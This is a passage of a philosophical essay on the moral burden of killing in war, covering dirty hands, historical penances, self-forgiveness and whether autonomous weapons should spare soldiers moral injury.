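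The sentry at the bridge is more like the men at the just execution. Walzer contrasts his politician with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just and is saddened by killing in it, but does no wrong. The sentry had dirty hands only if the baker still had a right not to be shot while the baker was firing at the sleeping men. That is much harder to believe than a captive's right not to be tortured.

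The idea fits leaders and senior commanders better because they often decide the fate of people who have attacked nobody. The commander may be right to blow up the ammunition depot knowing that he will probably kill the watchman, but the watchman has done nothing to lose his right to life. A political leader who orders a bombing campaign may make thousands of such decisions at once. Walzer also thinks that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions where they might have to do terrible things. Politicians have given up that right by seeking office, and they gain power and glory from holding it. But a conscript did not ask to be at the bridge, and even a volunteer doesn't choose the war.

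According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later came to allow leaders to break the deepest moral rules only in a "supreme emergency", such as the devastation of a whole people, and the politician's hidden bombs would fall well short of that. By this stricter standard, a leader who orders torture in a lesser crisis has simply done wrong and doesn't have dirty hands in Walzer's sense.

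Walzer is suspicious of a leader who suffers in private, because that leader decides for himself how much to suffer. He prefers the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution for the killings they thought necessary. He doesn't want politicians to die for their decisions, but he thinks fixing a penalty makes people look closely at how bad the act was. However, nobody, except perhaps a priest, is in a position to punish politicians.

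### Penance after battle

Priests once set penalties for ordinary soldiers who killed in war. Basil was a fourth-century bishop of Caesarea, in what is now Turkey, and barbarians raided his frontier diocese. In a ruling reproduced in In Communion's *St Basil on War and Repentance* (2006), he noted that earlier Christians hadn't counted killing in war as murder, but suggested that it might be wise to keep soldiers who had killed from communion for three years, because "their hands are not clean".

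SermonIndex's *Canon XXIII* gives Basil's terms for other killings as 20 years if voluntary and ten if involuntary. A man who killed by accident faced more than three times the penance of a soldier who killed on purpose, so Basil evidently considered more than intent. Walzer reads the unclean hands as a kind of impurity, which is close to guilt but not the same. According to the introduction to *Canonical Letters*, a translation of Basil's rulings, Basil cared more about the quality of a sinner's penance than about counting years mechanically.

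After the Battle of Hastings in 1066, the bishops of Normandy imposed penances on the army that had won. Ermenfrid of Sion, the pope's representative, confirmed them. Cowdrey (1969), in *Bishop Ermenfrid of Sion and the Penitential Ordinance*, thinks the bishops may have issued the rules as early as 1067. The penances for the battle itself included these:

| What the man had done | Penance |
|---|---|
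| Killed, and knew it | One year for each man killed |
| Wounded someone without knowing whether he died | 40 days for each man |
| Killed or wounded men without knowing how many | One day a week for life, or perpetual alms |
| Shot arrows that killed or wounded an unknown number | Three Lents |
| Wanted to strike someone but struck nobody | Three days |
| Fought only for gain | The full penance for homicide, usually seven years |
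| Fought as in a public war | Three years |

It isn't clear how the bishops meant to combine the three years for public war with the year for each man killed. But their list shows they assumed that a knight owed penance for what he had done, however he felt about it afterwards. His motive could add to the penance, and merely wanting to strike someone required a little. The bishops also went further than Basil. He had repeated the older view that killing in war wasn't murder, whereas they started from the penance for homicide and reduced it for public war out of mercy. They did this even though the pope had reportedly supported the invasion.

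A man could also discharge his penance. The Victorian historian Edward Freeman doubted that the ordinance was genuine, partly because King William, who had reputedly killed 2,000 Englishmen himself, would have owed 2,000 years of penance. Cowdrey answers that people commonly gave alms instead of serving out a penance. The ordinance doesn't mention William, but Cowdrey suggests that he may have discharged his penance by founding Battle Abbey.

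The sentry would have faced a year of penance under the first rule in the table, or three years under Basil's suggestion. If he did no wrong, either would be unfair as a punishment. Penance is easier to defend as a kind of cleansing, because people may need a way to return to ordinary life after doing something terrible, even if they were right to do it.

### If the war is unjust

The English dead at Hastings had been resisting an invasion. The baker may have been doing the same, and so far this has counted for nothing, because the law of war lets soldiers on both sides kill each other. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose main book on the subject is *Killing in War* (2009), thinks that the law and morality come apart here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

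1. A person becomes liable to defensive killing by being responsible for a threat of unjust harm.
2. A soldier who resists an unjust invasion by proper means threatens the invaders, but not unjustly.
3. So he keeps his right not to be killed.
4. So an invader who kills him wrongs him, even if the killing is lawful and the invader has identified his target correctly.

Similarly, a bank robber who shoots a guard for drawing a gun to stop him can't claim self-defence, since the guard did nothing to lose his right to life. McMahan thinks there are practical reasons for the law to treat both sides in a war alike, and that many soldiers have good excuses, because they are young, deceived or under pressure. He therefore doesn't conclude that courts should try every soldier who fought on the wrong side.

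Defenders of the moral equality of combatants, such as Skerker and colleagues, reply that soldiers on both sides have given up their right not to be killed by each other. They can also point out that a private can rarely judge whether a war is just, and that both armies usually think their cause is. This is a strong reason to excuse the private, but it doesn't show that the baker agreed to let invaders shoot him. McMahan's view of the baker's rights seems stronger, at least where the invasion is plainly unjust.

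If so, a correct lethal decision can still wrong the person it kills. The sentry was right about the rifle and the danger to his friends, but he may have been wrong about the war. If he had good grounds for thinking the war just, he is in much the same position as the soldier who shot the plumber, since both acted reasonably on a false belief about something that mattered. The lorry driver is then a better comparison, because the sentry can wish without reservation that neither he nor his friends had been at the bridge. If he had strong reasons to doubt the war and ignored them, some guilt fits.

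Guilt is much more fitting for the leader who started the war. He can't use the dirty hands defense, because it applies only to someone who did the right thing overall.

### Forgiving oneself

Gisbertz-Astolfi thinks a person who is really guilty can properly let go of his guilt, but not simply by deciding to. Victims may perhaps forgive whenever they like, but moral duty would make no sense if offenders could absolve themselves at will. An offender must first accept that he did wrong, then feel remorse, make amends where he can and work to become a better person, so that he has reason to think the act no longer reflects his character. Gisbertz-Astolfi distinguishes this self-forgiveness from excusing oneself, in which the offender talks himself out of the blame.

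Someone with a severe moral injury may be unable to start changing because he has lost the self-respect he needs to do it. Gisbertz-Astolfi answers by separating two kinds of respect. One depends on how well a person has behaved, and the offender has to earn it back. The other is due to every human being as someone capable of morality, and even the worst criminal keeps his claim to it. The injured person can recover this second kind of respect for himself straight away and start to change from there.

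These conditions suit a soldier who ignored his doubts about an unjust war. He can admit it, help the baker's daughter if she will accept help, and refuse to fight in the next such war. They suit Walzer's politician much less well. He can feel remorse and try to compensate the prisoner, but he can't honestly resolve never to repeat his order, because Walzer would expect him to give it again if hidden bombs threatened the city. The order also reflects his character, since people wanted a leader who would give it.

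He would have to do less under a fixed penance. Walzer says that once such a man has served a definite penalty, his hands are as clean as human hands can be, and Walzer doesn't require him to promise to act differently next time. The Norman bishops can't have expected such a promise either, because they set a reduced penance for men who killed the king's armed enemies after his coronation.

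## Whether the burden has moral value

The Norman bishops set penances for what a man had done in battle, but some critics of autonomous weapons care more about what a soldier feels. Paul Scharre, the former Ranger whose team spared the girl with the goats, asks what it would reveal about us "if no one slept uneasy at night" because machines had done our killing.

Scharre worries about a country that goes on killing people and has stopped minding. People in a country at peace may sleep well too, and there is nothing wrong with that. A country that kills without minding is worrying for at least four reasons, which writers often fail to distinguish. Its people may not understand what they are doing. They may be leaving all the suffering to their victims. Its soldiers may be too ready to kill, and its leaders too ready to go to war.

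"Uneasy" can also mean very different things. Suppose a surgeon has one liver and two patients who will die without it. Most of us would be alarmed if she found the choice trivial. We want her to be someone whom such a decision troubles, so that she takes more care over it. But few of us would want her to wake up every night for a year, which could also make her worse at treating her next patients.

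An army might also want its soldiers to be disposed to feel troubled by killing, but without the lasting injury that some veterans carry. It can't avoid that injury entirely, because a few of the soldiers who are troubled by killing won't recover. But it can accept that risk without thinking the injuries are good, much as it accepts that parachute training will break some ankles.

### Understanding what a death is

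Rosert and Sauer's complaint about outsourced "moral costs" is mostly about society. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they answer people who think it makes no difference whether a human or a machine kills you, since you are dead either way. They reply that it matters to the person dying, because a machine with no conception of taking a life treats her as a data point, and that it matters "even more for the society causing that death". Democracies already fight wars that place little political or financial burden on most citizens. If no soldier has to live with having killed either, Rosert and Sauer fear that society will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

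The idea seems to be that feeling is part of understanding. Suppose the interpreter at the bridge tells two sentries about the baker and his small daughter. Both can repeat every fact afterwards, but one reacts as he would to news of a broken window. We would naturally think he hasn't taken in what happened.

But a person can understand what death is and still feel nothing when someone dies. A nurse who has seen nine people die in one night may feel nothing at the tenth death because she is exhausted, though she hasn't forgotten what death is and would have cried on another night. The sentry worries us because he would feel nothing even if he were well rested.

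Heller argues that soldiers in a firefight rarely reflect on killing. This is a serious objection if the moral value of the burden depends on soldiers grasping the weight of a death before they fire. It matters less to Scharre, who asks how killing weighs on soldiers afterwards. Heller grants that soldiers who killed to survive may have burdened minds once the fight is over, and he even calls this a relevant difference between soldiers and machines.

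Heller adds that many soldiers feel nothing afterwards either, and cites the low rates of post-traumatic stress among drone crews. But a person can take a death seriously without having a disorder. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, quotes Scott Swanson, who in October 2001 became the first person to carry out an airstrike from another continent with an armed drone. Thirteen years later, Swanson wrote that the sight of a body flung about like a rag doll was still "burned into my memory", and a healthy person could have such a memory.

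Heller's replies show that a human decider doesn't guarantee that anyone will grasp what a death is, but not that the ability to grasp it is worthless. Rosert and Sauer's argument is weaker where it moves from soldiers to society. They assert that a society loses its norms when its soldiers stop carrying the burden, but they cite no evidence. Citizens can learn what killing is like from soldiers only if soldiers tell them, and many of the veterans in the therapy trial that Maguen's team ran had never told anyone.

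An essay on Jewish military ethics in the journal Sapir describes a meeting of Hamas leaders in a three-storey building in Gaza in September 2003. A bomb big enough to destroy the building would have killed many civilians. Avi Dichter, who ran Israel's Shin Bet security service, thought the strike was proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the military chief of staff, urged the prime minister to call it off, and he did. Israel instead fired a smaller missile at the third floor, but the meeting was on the first floor, and the Hamas leaders fled. Yaalon later described a "mirror test" of whether he could look at himself at the end of the day.

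The essay accepts that machines might make decisions as defensible as these, but argues that a moral accounting would be missing. In such an accounting, someone has to justify, before and after the attack, why he put one value above another, and learns from having to do so. This is a good reason to want a person involved, but it is a demand for reasons, which a calm person can meet as well as a tormented one.

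The two Israelis also show that strong feeling does little to settle such decisions. Yaalon's mother and Dichter's father were each the only member of their family to survive the Holocaust. Yaalon learned from his mother that Jews shouldn't be killed by others and shouldn't kill others either. Dichter concluded that he must never let anyone kill a Jew for being a Jew. Both men surely understood what a death is, but they still disagreed about the bomb.

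If the burden is valuable because it goes with understanding, the disposition is enough. A soldier who thinks about the baker for a week, and then for an hour every year, has understood the baker's death. Another soldier who can't hold a job for ten years because of it suffers far more, but doesn't understand it that much better.

### Sharing the cost

*Make Them Rare or Make Them Care* (Hereth and Evans, 2023) argues that autonomous weapons distribute harm unfairly. Hereth and Evans imagine an autonomous drone that bombs a military target and kills five civilians as a side effect. The drone can't feel guilt or grief, so only the civilians and the people who loved them bear the moral burden. Hereth and Evans think this is unjust, because whoever is responsible for unjust harm to others ought to share the burden of it.

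They conclude that armies face a dilemma. Engineers could try to build weapons capable of moral emotions, but this would send new beings capable of suffering into war, and armies want autonomous weapons partly to put fewer such beings at risk. Or armies could limit their use of autonomous weapons, but then more soldiers may die and the armies may not achieve their aims.

Heller would presumably reject both options, because he thinks the people who program or activate a machine can carry the burden of what it does. If the commander who sent the drone lies awake over the five civilians, she suffers too, along with their families. He suggests she might even feel a particular burden because the weapon is so powerful. He admits that she may feel less than a soldier who kills at close range, or a drone pilot who at least sees the person on a screen, but he regards this as a difference of degree.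 An army that wanted someone to carry the burden of the deaths could therefore leave the machine as it is and make sure the commander learned what it had done.

Even if the commander does suffer, "sharing" is an odd word for it. Friends who share a restaurant bill each pay less than one person would have paid alone, but when a soldier can't sleep after killing a woman's husband, her loss is no smaller. She will probably never know about his sleeplessness, and it does nothing for the dead man either. The soldier would help her more by explaining what had happened, apologising if he had wronged her husband, or giving her money, and he will probably do these things better if he is well.

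Hereth and Evans could answer that fairness sometimes matters even if nobody gains. If two brothers wreck a neighbour's boat and only one loses anything by it, the neighbour may resent the other's luck. This argument has some force, but only when the harm was unjust. The bomber at the checkpoint had lost his right not to be shot, so there was no unjust harm for the soldier to share in. The argument applies better to the watchman at the ammunition depot, if his death wronged him even though the attack was lawful. It gives no reason to value the burden that comes with most correct killings of fighters.

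Soldiers' distress is also poorly matched to their responsibility. The person who sees the bodies is often very young and may have had no part in choosing the war or even the target, while the leader who chose the war doesn't see them. Heller makes a similar point about physical danger. He writes that if a state goes to war without autonomous weapons, the soldiers it sends suffer for the lack of them, not its political and military leaders.

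In the worked example, an army that chose the soldier over machine A so that someone would share the burden of civilian deaths would cause 27 more deaths.

Unlike the argument about understanding, this one works only if somebody actually suffers. A burden that nobody bears isn't shared, so a disposition to be troubled would not be enough. It even seems to follow that a soldier who suffers for 40 years has treated his victims more fairly than one who suffers for a year. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that fairness instead requires those responsible to make amends.

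### Reluctance to fire

One reason Yaalon opposed the bomb in 2003 was that he still felt burdened by Israel's earlier strike on another Hamas leader, Salah Shahada, which had also killed more than a dozen non-combatants. If that burden changed his advice, it prevented further killing.

Enemark argues more generally that a government can use armed drones only if enough people are willing to operate them, so every person who refuses the job or leaves it limits the force the government can use. He notes that the US Air Force was chronically short of operators, which others had blamed on long shifts and stress. He suggests that the risk of moral injury may also have put people off, and gives three reasons why killing by drone might feel wrong even when it is legal.

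Because the operators are in no danger, their killing can feel like slaughter. Soldiers' willingness to die has traditionally been part of what entitles them to kill. Frank Percy Crozier, a sniper in the First World War, came to feel this way about shooting men who weren't threatening him, and wrote that "the game was dirty" and that he "had to give it up."

Operators based in the United States also go home after each shift to families and neighbours for whom killing is unthinkable, whereas a soldier abroad lives among people who do the same work. The camera lets operators watch a man for days while he drinks tea or does his laundry. An Air Force medical officer said this could make it harder to fire, because the man's routines may remind the operator of his own.

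Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator on American drones, took part in a strike on five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. His crew waited until the men had gone to bed and then killed them. Bryant later called the strike "cowardly murder".

His case also shows the trouble with relying on reluctance. If the men were fighters on their way to plant a bomb, killing them may have saved lives, and whether they were asleep or awake would have made no moral difference. Michael Walzer tells of a soldier in the First World War who was reluctant to shoot a German he saw taking a bath. The German would have been just as dangerous to the soldier's friends once he was dressed. This kind of reluctance depends on how much of a person's humanity the shooter can see, which has little to do with whether the shooter ought to kill him. It will also hold back a defending army as much as an invading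 one.

Still, reluctance has some use when soldiers have time. An operator who hates the thought of killing the man with the laundry may look again and notice that he isn't a fighter. Enemark would go further and allow governments to restrict drone strikes for the operators' sake, for example by permitting strikes only when friendly troops on the ground need immediate protection. Operators find those killings easier to justify, and drones would kill fewer people under such a rule. But the rule might not have protected the people the five men meant to attack.

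All of this concerns what people feel before they fire. A moral injury comes afterwards, so it can't prevent the killing that caused it. It can prevent later killings if the soldier leaves or becomes more careful, but it may also make them more likely. Enemark quotes Bertrand Russell's warning during the First World War that using force on people, even when justified, produces "a brutal and tyrannous state of mind". Some of the evidence on American soldiers back from Iraq is consistent with this, since those who had killed reported more anger. It would therefore be risky for an army to rely on its soldiers' injuries for restraint.

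Enemark says he is highlighting the risk of moral injury, not measuring it, and he accepts that many people who kill don't suffer it. So nobody knows how many killings reluctance prevents. Autonomous weapons would reduce that number, whatever it is, because a government that can't find enough willing operators could buy machines that don't need them.

### A volunteer and a butcher knife

The American lawyer Roger Fisher wanted the president to feel reluctance about ordering a nuclear attack. *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* (Galchen, 2025) describes him as a Harvard professor and former wartime pilot who advised both sides during the Iran hostage crisis. In his 1981 essay "Preventing Nuclear War," published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he worried that a president could easily order an attack without thinking about what it meant. An officer follows the president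 around with a case containing the launch codes. In a passage reprinted in ShortList's *People are sharing this chilling idea about nuclear war*, Fisher imagined the president discussing the matter at a staff meeting and announcing, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative."

Fisher suggested implanting a capsule containing the nuclear launch code next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a butcher knife. A president who wanted to kill tens of millions of people would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands and see the blood on the White House carpet. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* observes that the real system has no mechanism to make a president consider the moral weight of a launch.

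Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled. According to the version that the blogger siawyoung quotes in *roger fisher on proxy murder*, they told him that having to kill someone would "distort the President's judgment" and that he might never push the button. That was roughly what Fisher was hoping for, but his friends had a point. The horror of stabbing a man would be the same whether the attack was going to kill 10,000 people or 100 million, and whether or not there was a good reason for it. So the knife would make any attack much harder to order without helping the president weigh it. A president without a conscience would not be much deterred, and an enemy might be more tempted to attack if he thought a decent president couldn't bring himself to retaliate.

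Fisher could reply that the president's judgment is already distorted, because jargon hides the deaths from him, and that there are hardly any circumstances in which he should launch. This seems a reasonable answer for nuclear weapons, apart from the problem of deterrence. It is much less convincing for the sentry at the bridge, who had good reason to fire and a few seconds to do it.

The most useful part of Fisher's proposal is that it puts the burden on the person who makes the decision, before he makes it. A soldier's distress comes after the decision and is felt by someone else, so it could restrain leaders only if they or voters heard about it and cared.

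Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will probably make it easier for democracies to go to war, and he calls this the most persuasive objection to them. His concession is about casualties rather than remorse, since voters turn against wars when their own soldiers die, and machines would be destroyed in the soldiers' place. Heller thinks critics have understated the problem, because voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. He cites experiments in two Western countries in which support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose, even if the civilians belonged to a different religion or the action was more likely to succeed. On his view, more accurate machines would make the problem worse, because if they killed fewer civilians, governments would lose another reason to stay at peace.

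Carnegie Council's *Disengagement Meets the Army of None* (2018), written after one of Scharre's talks, comes a little closer to discussing the burden. It suggests that the American public might support military action, or at least not mind it, if no Americans had to take risks "or take decisions". People who don't have to consider whether a strike is worth dying for might also not consider whether it justifies killing.

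Soldiers' remorse is probably a much weaker restraint on war than soldiers' deaths, though. People at home learn of deaths within days and understand what they mean. The distress of soldiers who have killed may take months to appear, and many of them hide it. By the time a government learns how its soldiers are coping, it has usually been at war for a long while.

Even if soldiers' moral burden did restrain leaders, using soldiers in this way would be hard to justify. Heller quotes the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who object to giving up available protections for soldiers and civilians in order to discourage war. They say this treats the endangered people as hostages, "mere means to pressure political leaders". They had protection from weapons in mind, but the objection seems at least as strong when soldiers lose their peace of mind. Using soldiers this way is even harder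 to justify in a country like Ukraine, which Heller mentions, because its leaders didn't choose to be invaded and its soldiers would carry the burden without preventing anything.

Soldiers also have an interest in their government not starting foolish wars. If keeping human decision-makers halved the number of wars, a recruit might sensibly prefer an army that kept them, even knowing that she might have to kill and would suffer for it. She would be accepting the burden partly for her own sake. But she would want evidence that this would prevent wars, and there is very little.

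She might also ask why the burden should be hers when leaders could carry more of it directly. No one has to die to make that happen, because a law could require whoever authorises the use of autonomous weapons to watch recordings of what the weapons did, read the names of the dead, and explain in public why the killing should continue. This would rely on leaders being disposed to feel troubled, which some aren't, but so does every other version of the argument about leaders, including Fisher's.

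### Claude Eatherly

Major Claude Eatherly flew ahead of the bomber on 6 August 1945 to check the weather over Hiroshima, and sent the signal to go ahead. According to the writer Robert Jungk, Eatherly did not know what part he was playing. From 1959 he exchanged letters with the philosopher Günther Anders, which they published as *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), with a foreword by Jungk.

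In Jungk's account, Eatherly refused to let people celebrate him as a hero after the war. He worked for an oil company in Houston and rose to sales manager, but at night he dreamed of people burning. He posted banknotes to Hiroshima with letters in which he sometimes condemned what he had done and sometimes excused it. He tried to kill himself twice. He forged a cheque for a trivial sum and went to prison, then held up a business in Dallas and took nothing. Jungk thinks he wanted punishment and hoped to discredit the idea of the war hero by disgracing himself. The courts sent him to hospital instead, where doctors treated him with insulin. His wife divorced him, and a court barred him from visiting his children.

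Anders saw all this as a sign of health. In his first letter, as Taratko recounts on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, he dismissed the idea that Eatherly was mentally ill and praised his moral vigour. Anders (1961) told him that modern technology had made a new kind of guilt possible. People can now help cause things they can't foresee and would never agree to if they could, and so become "guiltless guilty". He called Eatherly a forerunner, because anyone might be in the same position tomorrow.

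A commander who activates an autonomous weapon today might be in Eatherly's position. Eatherly's story therefore gives Heller some support, because it suggests that a person can feel terrible about deaths even if all he did was send a signal. But most of the men who took part in the atomic raids seem to have reacted differently. One of them was rumoured to have entered a monastery, but he had actually become the director of a chocolate factory. Jungk knew this and still called the rumour "more true than reality".

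That remark bothered a reviewer for The Spectator (1962), who accepted that Eatherly was overwhelmed by horror but suspected that the book was helping to create a myth and putting the facts and ordinary humanity second. Jungk himself reports that Eatherly had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after 13 months of patrols over the South Pacific and two years before Hiroshima, so some of his later suffering might have come whatever he had done on 6 August. He could have been both ill and right to be horrified, but in that case we can't judge his insight by how ill he was.

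Eatherly probably understood better than many of his contemporaries what the bomb had done to people, but he would have understood it just as well if he had never gone to hospital. He took on some of the victims' losses when he sent them money, though it can't have helped much. Losing his children helped nobody in Hiroshima, and the children suffered for something they had no part in. The burden also fell on the wrong man. Truman claimed to have slept well, while Eatherly needed drink and pills to get through the night.

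Eatherly's suffering came too late to restrain anyone in August 1945, and it didn't restrain Truman afterwards. In 1950, the year Eatherly first attempted suicide, Truman announced that the United States would build the hydrogen bomb.

Eatherly's best chance of restraining leaders was to speak as a witness. A government would have found it hard to ignore a former officer who had helped destroy a city and who said steadily and in public that nobody should do it again. Eatherly wanted to be that witness, but he had a criminal record and years of psychiatric treatment, so anyone who disliked his message could attribute it to his illness. He would have helped Anders's cause and his own children more if Hiroshima had troubled him without making him ill.

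## Whether machines should relieve soldiers of the burden

Claude Eatherly, who checked the weather over Hiroshima before the atomic bombing, might have had a happier life if a machine had done that job. Riesen (2022) argues in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armies have a strong moral reason to spare their soldiers this sort of harm by letting machines do the killing.

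He starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Strawser used it in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. If an army acting justly can use drones in place of crewed aircraft without losing much capability, he argued, it has a duty to do so. Riesen's shorter version of his own article, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, extends the principle roughly as follows:

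1. In a just war, a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk that it could avoid while fighting as effectively.
2. Soldiers also run psychological risks, such as depression and PTSD, and a moral risk, which is the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful death.
3. These harms are bad for soldiers too, so the state should spare them unnecessary psychological and moral risk as well.
4. Autonomous weapons would reduce these risks, because fewer people would make life-and-death decisions, and no other feasible measure would reduce them as much.
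5. So a state fighting a just war has a strong moral reason to use autonomous weapons, once they keep the laws of war as well as human-operated systems do on average.

The condition in step 5 is important because without it, civilians could die for the sake of soldiers' peace of mind. The machine only has to be as good as a human-operated system. Machine A in the worked example would meet this condition as far as distinction goes, but machine B kills nine more civilians than the soldier and presumably would not. Riesen leaves open whether other reasons outweigh his. Strawser thought that the objections to autonomous weapons outweighed his own principle.

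The amount of relief in step 4 is uncertain. In the survey of American soldiers back from Afghanistan, killing an enemy was associated with about four extra cases of PTSD per 100 soldiers. If the killing caused the difference, a machine that did it for them would spare about four in 100 from PTSD. Keeping soldiers off the battlefield would spare more of them, but remotely piloted drones do that too. The claim that nothing else would work as well is also doubtful, since therapy that deals directly with the killing seems to help.

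Soldiers risk doing wrong more by firing out of rage or carelessness than by killing correctly. The soldier who shot the bomber at the checkpoint is not culpable, and neither is a careful soldier who makes an honest mistake. A machine can spare soldiers the temptation to fire out of rage and the chance of being careless, but they already have some control over both.

### Dividing the blame

Riesen supports his extension with an imagined drone strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. One commander could decide alone, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders could hold a secret vote. Suppose either would order the strike, and that this would be the wrong decision given the information available. He prefers the panel, even if it is no more likely than the commander to be right, because it spreads the guilt. He compares culpability to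 pain, saying it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one unit each, although the total is the same.

The comparison works only if blame divides like that. When three men plan a robbery together, each is guilty of the whole robbery. If eleven people knowingly vote for a wrongful killing, each may likewise be about as guilty as the commander would have been alone. The panel would then make more people guilty without much reducing anyone's guilt. A panel may still be a good idea because its members can correct each other, but Riesen sets that advantage aside by assuming that the panel does no better than the commander.

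He expects autonomous weapons to shift culpability for mistakes from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers, governments and the international bodies that set standards, and he thinks it belongs there. This is fair where those people chose the war or skimped on testing. He recognises that drone pilots who feel less responsible might kill more carelessly, but says that spreading responsibility can't change how a machine behaves. However, it can affect how carefully people test the machine and how carefully an officer checks that conditions such as fog are within its limits.

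Riesen also argues that a machine has no life to lose, so it can take risks to disarm or capture a man whom a soldier would have to shoot. He mentions John Canning's hope for a machine that would target weapons instead of people, so that a civilian who keeps a gun for protection might lose the gun and live. Nobody would then bear the burden of having killed him. But as Riesen says, remotely piloted machines could do this too, and a person could still make the decision.

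### Damage to character

In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armies must replace soldiers with machines to prevent moral injury. Unlike Riesen, who is concerned with soldiers' well-being, they treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just institutions have a moral commitment to prevent.

They ask whether autonomous weapons can reduce the risk of moral injury more effectively than similar solutions, and whether preventing it this way would be desirable or would have ethical implications that make it unsuitable. They compare moral injury with an opposite danger to character, *moral deskilling*, which is the loss of moral abilities that people no longer use. They find "problematic trade-offs" between preventing moral injury and cultivating military virtue. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites them as holding that replacing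 soldiers is ethically imperative, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the trade-offs they describe.

The idea that moral injury damages character fits some veterans better than others. A man who wakes at night because he shot a bomber isn't a worse man for it. But if he comes to distrust everyone and can't be gentle with his children, he has lost what most people would call a virtue.

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, give some reason to worry about deskilling. They argue that soldiers need practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters morally and decide well, even when they fight from a safe distance. Rules don't replace it, because someone has to interpret them and recognise exceptions. People develop practical wisdom by imitating good role models and practising repeatedly. An officer whose machines have made every decision for ten years may have had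 little chance to do either when a machine fails and he has to decide about a child with some goats.

But no decent army would have its soldiers kill people just to stay in practice. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and officers could rehearse hard decisions in exercises, including decisions to hold fire. Deskilling is therefore a strong reason to train people, but a weaker reason to leave real killings to them. The second reason would be stronger if exercises turned out to prepare people poorly for real decisions.

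### Whether the operator is spared

Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that the burden would disappear. He thinks an operator may become *morally enmeshed* with a machine, meaning that she feels responsible for what it does even though it chose the target.

Part of Alexander's case comes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who denied that we can neatly separate people from the tools they use. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say the chimp and the stick reach it together. Alexander sees the same union in the Marines' rifle creed, in which the Marine and the rifle become part of each other. He also points to commanders, who feel the moral burden of what their troops do out of their sight.

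Some soldiers have become attached to robots. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for damaged ones, and asked engineers to repair a particular robot without replacing its parts. In rare cases soldiers risked their lives to protect one. Alexander also compares the operator to Bernard Williams's lorry driver and to the owner of a driverless car that kills a pedestrian. The owner would probably feel terrible even though she was only a passenger.

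The evidence about robots shows that soldiers grow attached to machines, not that they feel guilty about what the machines do. The driverless car is a better comparison, but it concerns the death of an innocent person, and Alexander is mainly worried about machines that break the law of war. His argument is therefore stronger for the 18 civilians machine A kills than for the 90 fighters it kills. He calls his article a theoretical exploration and accepts that only some operators would suffer moral injury. He says the only data on new military technology and moral distress come from drone crews.

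Still, he has found a difficulty for Riesen, who, like Heller, thinks the machine only extends human decision-making. If so, people are still responsible for its killings, and the officer who releases it has more reason to feel responsible than she would if the machine were a separate agent. Riesen can say that the officer shares the responsibility with many others, but the officer may be the only one of them who knows what happened that night.

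Autonomous weapons could also concentrate the burden. Suppose machine A does the work of 30 soldiers and one officer releases it. Then 29 fewer people have killed, but she is responsible for 108 deaths. Riesen says the badness of culpability grows with its amount. If distress also grew, and faster than the number of deaths, this might be worse than having 30 soldiers do the killing. The survey of soldiers back from Afghanistan gives some hope that distress doesn't grow this way, since those who had killed several enemies seemed no more likely to have PTSD than those who had killed one. But the effects of killing two or three people with a rifle may not predict the effects of releasing a machine that kills 108.

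### Blame and unwanted witnessing

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) is about people whom militaries put in situations where they can't act well. Militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to bad apples, who kill deliberately, or mad apples, who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds *cooked apples*, good soldiers whom a system of people and machines has left with little chance to prevent harm. They may be blamed for that harm or blame themselves.

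One way to "cook" a soldier is to make him a *moral crumple zone*, an operator who can absorb the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software kept changing how it classified her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact and as something else 1.5 seconds before. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the test driver grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before.

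The driver had been on her phone, and the law held her responsible and not Uber. She could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, which left her alone for hundreds of miles with a car that rarely made mistakes. Researchers have known since studies of British radar operators in the 1940s that people watching for rare events gradually stop noticing them, so few people could have done her job reliably.

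Devitt's military example is the Kunduz hospital attack, after which the American military disciplined twelve of the sixteen people involved. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the 42 deaths, and Devitt reports that nobody answered. The case is less clear than the car crash, because some of the blame may have been fair: a general was among the twelve, and the crew had mistaken a hospital for a Taliban base. The stronger complaint is that nobody examined the system behind the mistake.

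The other danger Devitt describes is that an operator becomes an *extreme moral witness*, who experiences the humanity of his targets so intensely that harming them violates his beliefs. The Reaper pilot who watched a boy gather up his father's body may have come close to this. Giving the decision to a machine wouldn't by itself have helped him if he still had to watch the screen afterwards to assess the damage.

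Devitt suggests that AI could assess damage, limit how many seconds of disturbing footage any one person sees, or divide the footage among a team. She wants operators to feel responsible rather than indifferent, but not to take on more responsibility than their part warrants. She thinks an army that builds such a system without considering its effect on its operators is negligent.

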